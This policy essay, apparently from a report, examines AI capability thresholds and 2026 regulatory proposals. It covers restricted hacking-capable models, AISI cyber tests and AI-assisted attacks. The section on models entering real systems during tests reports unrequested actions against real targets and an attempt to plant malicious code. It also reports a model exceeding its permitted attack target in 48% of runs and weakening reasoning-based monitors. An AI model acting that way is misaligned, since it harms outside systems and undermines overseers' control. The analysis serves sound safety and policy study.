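Two months later, Anthropic placed much stricter limits on a new model, although it had no threshold for hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

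Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other AI developers, including some who might not be careful, to have similar models before long, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

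Anthropic's evidence for restricting Claude Mythos included flaws that the software's developers could check and repair, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 on the basis of text samples and a list of worries. This persuaded some independent observers, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations.

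Despite the restriction, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key in April that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors never had the model's parameters, so they could not keep a copy.

The general public waited nine weeks for access to a model of this class. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, dates the first public release to 9 June. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and to approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5. According to announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, US export controls then made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations once the government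 approved. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion in nine weeks. If withholding a useful model costs $5 billion a year in lost benefits, the nine-week delay cost about $860 million. The delay was worthwhile if it prevented harm equal to at least 1% of nine weeks' cybercrime, either during the delay or later, because the partners had fixed flaws before attackers could exploit them. It could plausibly have prevented that much harm even if no catastrophe was averted.

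Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to release Mythos Preview, so its cautious decision to withhold the model that spring depended on its managers' judgement. OpenAI's High threshold would not have required more caution, since a company can put adequate safeguards in place without withholding a model. Outsiders still can't tell how capable a future model would have to be for Anthropic to withhold it too.

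### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview may already have met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of the flaws, and developed many ways to exploit them, without human guidance. About four months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, moved tests into isolated environments, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and could call in a security team.

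In September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, which therefore can't measure further improvement.

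The model went first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying users. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the released version permits only defensive uses and that OpenAI is giving defenders access to the stronger functions in stages. InfoQ notes that OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. This weakens the monitors introduced in August, which rely on that reasoning.

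The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since checked the rating independently. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

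| Model | OpenAI's rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In AISI's test, the model that OpenAI had rated High never succeeded and the two it had rated Critical always did, which is an unusually clear confirmation of a threshold. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating. They don't prove that the models meet every part of the definition, because it refers to many real systems and AISI tested one simulated network.

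AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Success rates on it no longer distinguish the best models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as its predecessor.

There is less evidence about open-weight models. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. The security blogger considered GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, as capable as Mythos 5 by August, but gave no scores. If that is right, the lead over open-weight models was also about four months. The blogger may have overrated GLM 5.3, since a model can find many flaws and still fail to take over a well-defended network.

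### What attackers did

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast the general pattern well. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, it expected AI-assisted searches for software flaws to bring the most significant change. It also expected most groups outside the leading states to adapt commercial and open models. According to ISMS.online's summary, the NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions rather than produce new kinds of attack.

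The increase in attacks did not appear for months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, was still predicting an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

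Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that was designed to test an organisation's own defences and that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Compared with people, the AI tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC thought ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

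Japan's figures rose more sharply. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. There can be more reports than attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier may lead many of its customers to file a report, but it would take a lot of duplicates to explain a rise this large.

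Counts of software flaws look calmer at first. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, roughly the same share as before, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But a steady share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws also doubled:

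1.4% of 50,000 = 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400

If defenders had found and fixed all the extra flaws before anyone could exploit them, the number of exploited flaws would have stayed near 700 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The steady share is therefore less reassuring than it seems. It also doesn't show that AI carried out the additional attacks, and attackers may not yet have exploited flaws recorded in the autumn.

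According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 31% of the breaches in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before. Verizon's reports cover past cases, so much of that increase probably came before Mythos Preview. The models released in 2026 therefore can't have caused all of the rise.

### Whether the threshold mattered

There is strong evidence that models in 2026 crossed a capability threshold OpenAI had defined beforehand, and a government laboratory confirmed it. The harm that followed is harder to connect to that threshold. Both of OpenAI's levels mainly concern well-defended targets and unknown flaws, while the autumn's attackers mostly went after organisations that had neglected basic security. A threshold based on hardened targets measures the wrong thing for this kind of crime, because a mediocre model that can attack many poorly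 secured organisations at almost no cost may do more total damage than a brilliant one that can breach a well-defended target.

Safeguards on the leading models could do little about attackers who used open-weight models, but they may have prevented something worse. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for a median of $168, a price any criminal could afford, yet the NCSC had seen no novel weaknesses exploited in the autumn's attacks. The safeguards may have kept criminals from using the models' full abilities, or criminals may not have needed those abilities while so many easier targets remained. The NCSC's evidence is also limited, because defenders notice noisy attacks and could have missed a skilled intruder who used a stronger model quietly.

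The early months of Project Glasswing probably helped too, by uncovering more than 10,000 serious flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. Nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have used. A share of 1.4% would be about 140, but the true figure could be much higher because attackers prefer serious flaws in widely used software.

A better comparison will be possible when an open-weight model can solve something like Zero Energy, because its users can remove any safeguards. If attacks on well-defended organisations then rise quickly, the restrictions of 2026 delayed them; if not, the fear of the strongest models was exaggerated, at least for ordinary crime. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of AISI's results, already argues that the progress of these models changes every organisation's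 risk calculation.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

Most of these safeguards protect the public from a released model. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during testing, in most cases by basic means. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

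AISI, by contrast, had given the models internet access on purpose. In late July it ran one challenge 122 times with several models whose safeguards were off. In ten runs, the models took unrequested actions against real targets. The security blogger counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of these runs, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

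A threshold that takes effect at release does nothing to prevent such incidents. Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so it is least protected while they are measuring how dangerous it is. Mythos 5 had been available to approved organisations for over six weeks when AISI ran its challenge, and the safeguards already in place for customers did not help.

OpenAI's framework covers part of this gap, since its rules for Critical models apply before release, as they did to GPT-6 Astra in August. But GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High, so those rules did not apply to it. OpenAI later built a test based on an incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face. When OpenAI ran Sol without the usual safeguards, it went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48% of attempts, compared with 0% for Astra. A threshold based on capability alone would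 therefore have put the stricter controls on Astra, the stronger hacker, even though Sol was more likely to go beyond its permitted target.

Timing is also a problem, because a company finds out that a model is Critical by running it, and by then the model has already had a chance to do damage. The controls would have to start before the first test, based on how the previous model performed. OpenAI took a step toward such a rule in December 2025, when it decided to plan as though each new model could reach High. If it applied the same assumption to testing, it would put every successor to a High model in an isolated network from the start, and could loosen the controls once it had results.

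## Rules designed to withstand wrong predictions

OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach High, a rule that works even if its forecasts are wrong. If a model falls short of High, the company has wasted some effort, but if it reaches High, the safeguards are already in place. Legislators can similarly choose rules that do little harm when a threshold is too low and still give some protection when it is too high.

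In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had not asked for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought models might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on their own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and report incidents. After Claude Mythos Preview, Amodei considered the risks definite enough to justify stricter rules.

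### The federal proposals of 2026

In early June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of models. Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for a compulsory system. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision. The plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) went further and included several ways for a government to stop a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

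On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stricter law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the law's main provisions.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Outside testing | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, June | Companies that volunteer | Review before release | None, since the review is voluntary |
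| OpenAI, June | Frontier models, with no defined threshold | Compulsory government evaluation before release | None |
| Anthropic, June | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research | An independent evaluator reviews the company's risk report | Several options, from fines to a ban on further releases |
| Amodei, November | New frontier models | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | Yes, including over internal training and use |

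### Compute as the first filter

Anthropic's June framework uses training compute much as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. If a model crosses 10^25 FLOP and its developer is large enough, the developer is legally required to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Crossing the threshold doesn't legally classify the model as dangerous.

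This design mainly protects against a threshold that fires too early, because a false alarm leads to a test instead of a ban. Suppose that a test costs $1 million, detects nine dangerous models out of ten, and leads to safeguards that avert half of a $50 billion loss. On average it saves

0.9 × 0.5 × $50 billion × *p* = $22.5 billion × *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model would otherwise cause the loss. The test is worth its cost if *p* is above one in 22,500. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 53 models lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and testing all of them would cost $53 million. A government that attaches only a test to its threshold can therefore afford to set the number low.

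The filter, though, works only if the tests behind it distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic's quick biology tests are saturated and no longer do this, so running more models through them would not help.

A dangerous model can also fall below the filter's compute threshold. Anthropic concedes that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models "may fall" over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but the framework does not. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, would therefore be exempt however rich its developer was.

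### Regulating the developer

A government can also regulate by company instead of by model. In a paper on this entity-based approach, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested that a law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. The duties would then cover how the company works as well as what its models can do. A test of a finished model can't show whether the company protects its secret training methods or would notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

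When developers have many ways to add capability, their spending is a better guide than the compute used for any single model. A company can keep a new model below a compute threshold by distilling a large model into a small one or adding a little reasoning training, but it can't easily hide a billion-dollar research budget. An entity-based rule reduces the risk of measuring the wrong thing and still works when the link between compute and capability changes.

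The Carnegie approach is weakest against small, efficient developers. Magic spent about $500,000 on the run that matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a spending test would not cover a company that did nothing else. A group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards spends even less. The approach assumes that the worst new dangers will appear first at the companies with the largest budgets, which has been true so far.

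Anthropic combines both approaches, and the combination is now disputed. In October David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the beginning of his post on X. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he complained that small developers would find the costs harder to bear than big laboratories would. The report put the threshold about 100 times below the frontier.

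Leading models do now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the 10^25 threshold. But under the June framework, training a model with 10^25 FLOP does not by itself bring a company under the law. A startup that spends $10 million on such a training run and earns $50 million a year would have no duties. If the duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but at most 0.4% of the revenue of one that qualifies through its sales. If the bill in Congress keeps the money test, it therefore answers most of the objection as it applies to startups today.

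Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. As computing gets cheaper, almost any software company will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and only the $500 million test will limit which companies the law covers. Anthropic would adjust that figure for inflation, but not for the growth of the AI industry. A company with $50 million in AI revenue that triples its sales every year would exceed it in just over two years. By then the company would no longer be small, but its models might still be far behind the frontier. Covering such companies would waste effort, but it wouldn't ruin startups.

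A related problem Khan identifies in OpenAI's plan is that audits and evaluations create a financial barrier for any startup that tries to enter the frontier tier. OpenAI also did not define the threshold or say who would pay.

Anthropic's $1 billion spending test also closes a gap in California's law, which places only light duties on a well-funded laboratory with few customers. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1 billion, so a company that did one such run in a year would meet the test even if it sold nothing.

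Sacks's disagreement with Anthropic goes beyond the number. In September he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Someone who holds that view will object to compulsory tests at 10^27 as well.

### Lines that move

Any fixed number goes out of date, so Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. Recent estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 in a year. An error of that size matters little for a threshold that only triggers tests. A yearly review would work less well for a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1, which could happen the week after a review.

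A regular schedule also makes it harder to move a threshold for convenience, because the review date doesn't depend on anyone's product launch. But the reviewers need the power and the will to act. California's technology department can only recommend changes, while the European Commission can change its threshold and has spent more than a year considering whether to do so. In the United States, an agency that revises a binding rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. Khan considers this a useful protection, since an agency that can change its rules freely is open to pressure from the companies that know the most about the technology.

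A threshold set relative to the largest model needs no review, but it can exempt a dangerous model once somebody trains a bigger one. A capability index avoids this problem by scoring what models can do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests using one, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to adjust rules on how companies use their compute. The government would require each company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research. It would raise these minimums if the index rose too fast and could relax them if progress slowed.

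This rule doesn't require anyone to predict how much compute a dangerous model takes, so it still works if the amount turns out to be higher or lower than expected. However, it depends heavily on how well the index measures progress. METR's analyses put Anthropic's progress on a version of this index at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. The government would leave the rules alone at the low end and tighten them sharply at the high end. Companies could also train their models to do well or badly on the benchmarks, which is why Lifland and colleagues want some of the tests to be private. A general index is also almost useless for detecting particular dangers, since a model that designs viruses but can't answer a question in English would score close to zero.

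*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes controlling the pace of AI development without measuring capability. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an auditor would check the figures, and the law would cap the share that goes into making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. Larsen had proposed the licence at 70% on MMLU in 2023, and the new plan replaces that guess about where danger begins with a limit on all frontier research.

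But someone still has to decide what counts as making a model more capable. A better way to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model safer and also help train a stronger one. Under the safety minimum proposed by Lifland and colleagues, auditors would check that the company had published nearly all the code and results of the research, rather than judge its purpose. A company would have little reason to put its most valuable ideas for new models into work that its competitors can read.

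### Counting inference compute

Training thresholds miss the ability that a model gains when it thinks for longer, so it seems natural to count inference compute as well. Ord's rule of thumb offers a way to do it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 24.6 in powers of ten. With 100 times as much inference as usual, its effective training compute would be

24.6 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.0

which is California's threshold of 10^26. (This assumes that the gains continue that far, and they often level off sooner.)

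Users choose how much inference to buy, usually after the developer has released the model. The same copy of R1 could be below the threshold for a student with a homework question and above it for someone who pays for a hundred attempts. A regulator therefore can't give the model one official figure, and a developer can't calculate one before release.

It makes more sense to count inference in the test than in the threshold. Testers could report what a model achieves for $100, $10,000 and $1 million of computing per task, and the law could require safeguards if a model becomes dangerous at a price that a criminal group could pay. The UK AI Security Institute already reports something like this, including that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended practice network for $168. Testers should also take expensive results seriously, because prices fall quickly. By Ruiloba Portilla's estimates,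 a result that costs $10,000 with today's models would cost about $140 to $370 with those available a year later.

Governments could also monitor inference as it happens. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them. For example, a cloud provider could check the identity of customers who buy large amounts of inference, as banks do with people who move large sums of money. Monitoring inference would catch some dangerous uses of models that no training threshold covers. But it would also require looking at what people ask, which intrudes on their privacy much more than inspecting a training run does.

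Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative company and users of low or medium skill. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls inside it. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

### Arguments instead of levels

In the policies described so far, a regulator or company decides in advance what to measure. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended a different approach for the industry, in which a developer whose model reaches certain capability thresholds should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. The developer can use whatever evidence fits the model, including tests nobody had thought of when the policy was written.

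Requiring developers to argue that risk is low is a sensible response to thresholds that turned out to be impossible to test. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had set an upper limit that no model could reach in the trial it ran. A developer who has to make an argument can drop a broken test and explain why. This approach also works when safeguards go out of date, because the developer has to show that the risk is low rather than that it has installed every safeguard on an old list.

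Another reason, according to GovAI's analysis, is that the earlier policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold. Admitting it could have forced the company to adopt very costly protections or even to pause. Anthropic can now report a high level of risk without automatically having to take those steps, which should make its reports more honest.

The drawback is that a high level of risk no longer automatically triggers any action. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it recommends strong arguments to the whole industry without promising to provide them itself in all cases. It also dropped an earlier promise to provide such an argument for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the new policy, partly for this reason. They came to see it more positively, mainly because its risk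 reports and public list of safety goals give outsiders more information about what the company is doing. They were also less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the old policy already contained an escape clause for when competitors did not take similar precautions.

The larger weakness is that the company judges its own argument. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but its February policy guaranteed outside review only if the model was highly capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. GovAI compares this to Anthropic grading its own homework. METR's review of the February risk report suggests that outsiders make a difference, since METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate.

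Lifland and colleagues would let outside assessors estimate the risk and have the government enforce a maximum, for example a 1% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster per company per month. That is a risk threshold in its purest form, and it would cover dangers that no capability test anticipates. It also shows how easily a small number can mislead, because a 1% monthly risk adds up:

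1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11% a year

Most people would find that limit far too high for even one company, and no one could measure whether a company's risk in a given month was 0.5% or 2%. Lifland and colleagues think this could be the best system, but they would introduce it last because it needs skilled assessors and gives a malicious or incompetent government much room for abuse.

### Outside testing with the power to block

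An outside tester can catch a weak argument, but only someone with legal power can stop the company from releasing the model anyway. In June Amodei compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models and the government to block or reverse the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.

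Giving an agency the final decision protects the public when a company moves its own threshold. It can also help when a threshold is triggered too late, because an agency that can restrict a model after release can correct some mistakes. The agency can't do this for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI's plan would make testing compulsory but give it little force. CAISI could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without an evaluation. The weaker the agency's staff and equipment, the less the test would matter. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run the evaluations itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

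Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the best models and publish a review. To stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and, in important cases, randomly assign one with a good rating.

The framework offers governments several ways to limit an agency's power. In one, the agency could act only if a company had failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or given too little time or access, or if the assessment found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. The agency might also have to go to court first. These limits guard against an official who blocks a company for political reasons.

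They also don't cover inconclusive tests, which have been the usual result in biology. Anthropic's own policy required stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on the basis of doubt alone, but under the narrow version of the law it proposed, the agency would have had no grounds to act. Aviation regulators instead require the manufacturer to show that the aircraft is safe.

A law could require developers to add inexpensive safeguards, such as filters for certain questions, if testers can't rule out a danger, and let the agency block a model only if testers find positive evidence of a serious danger. The earlier arithmetic supports this split, since a $20 million safeguard was worthwhile above a probability of 0.08%, while withholding a useful model for a year was worthwhile only above 20%. Lifland thinks contested decisions are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but he would still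 rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace them. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, a position Mowshowitz shares. Several laws with different thresholds provide some protection, because one may cover a model that another misses, but they also create extra work for companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

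### Models that never reach the public

A rule that takes effect at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model can still break into outside systems during a test, be stolen, or help the company build a stronger one. If safety rules make release expensive, a company has more reason to keep its best models to itself.

Anthropic's June framework only partly covers these models. A developer would have to publish a detailed report on a model when releasing it for general use. The developer's six-monthly risk report would also have to cover internal models that were "substantially riskier" than the public ones, but the developer would decide which models qualified. Between two reports, a developer could finish a model, use it to help train its successor and retire it.

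The framework's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers stealing or tampering with a model's parameters, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Most of the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 probably would not have qualified, although regulators would want to know about them.

Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties in European law would apply to AI systems used inside a company. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for such use, whereas the *New York Times* reported that the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Both may be right, because employees who use a model for their daily work are not testing it.

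Amodei's November plan would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would let the government block either step. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the company. The plan applies the entity-based idea and would give outsiders a chance to learn about dangerous models that have no release date.

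He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The rule gives the company and its evaluators time to study each such model before it influences the next, without requiring anyone to predict which model will be able to automate research.

Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's from the most dangerous ones, in which case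 the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Two estimates of the effect use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. The first column of results shows Lifland's estimate for when AI fully automates AI research. The second shows the estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to superintelligence |
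|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two, and a wait of 60 days falls well short of that. The two estimates agree, but this is weak evidence because they share a model with very uncertain assumptions. Still, the reason for the small effect is convincing whatever the exact numbers. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much longer lag, perhaps nine months.

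The waiting period also depends on a threshold, because it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its models in many small steps could claim that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. A law could prevent this evasion by comparing each new model with the last one to complete the full wait, so that small gains add up.

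### Protection that needs no threshold

Some precautions work no matter which model an attacker uses or when it became dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. On that view, a government gains more by preparing hospitals, companies and public agencies than by trying to identify the first dangerous model.

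Anthropic devotes the second half of its June framework to similar measures. To protect against biological attacks, it wants monitoring that can detect unknown pathogens, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, and checks by sellers of synthetic DNA on their orders and customers. To protect against hacking, it wants governments to pay for the maintenance of important open-source software and to help water utilities, schools and hospitals with basic security. It also wants public agencies to be able to process 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each in under a week.

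These measures can avert more harm than a stronger safeguard on a single model. Suppose 40% of would-be attackers use models with safeguards and the rest use open-weight models. If the safeguards stop half of the attackers they apply to, they avert 20% of the harm. A DNA screening rule that stops 30% of attackers, whichever model they use, averts 30%. The screening rule therefore has the larger *r* in the formula *p* > *C*/(*rL*), and its *r* doesn't shrink when a new open-weight model appears. Much of the spending would be worthwhile even if fears about AI proved exaggerated, because respirators also help in a natural epidemic and patched software also resists human hackers.

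Governments that invest in resilience still have to make some predictions. Monitoring networks and stockpiles take years to build, so officials must decide now which threats to prepare for. Spending on pathogen detection does not protect the power grid from attack. Organisations have also known about some basic precautions for years without adopting them. The NCSC thought that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026.

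Liability law has a similar advantage, since a court can hold a careless company responsible without deciding whether its model crossed a capability threshold. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they have complied with every AI regulation. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone can't ensure safety. Courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than its assets.

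Preparation is furthest behind for models that escape human control. Anthropic describes the resilience agenda for loss of control and automated research as "less mature" than the one for biology and hacking. Anthropic suggests developing ways to detect and shut down such models, but it has no list of proven measures comparable to respirators for biological threats or software patches for hacking.
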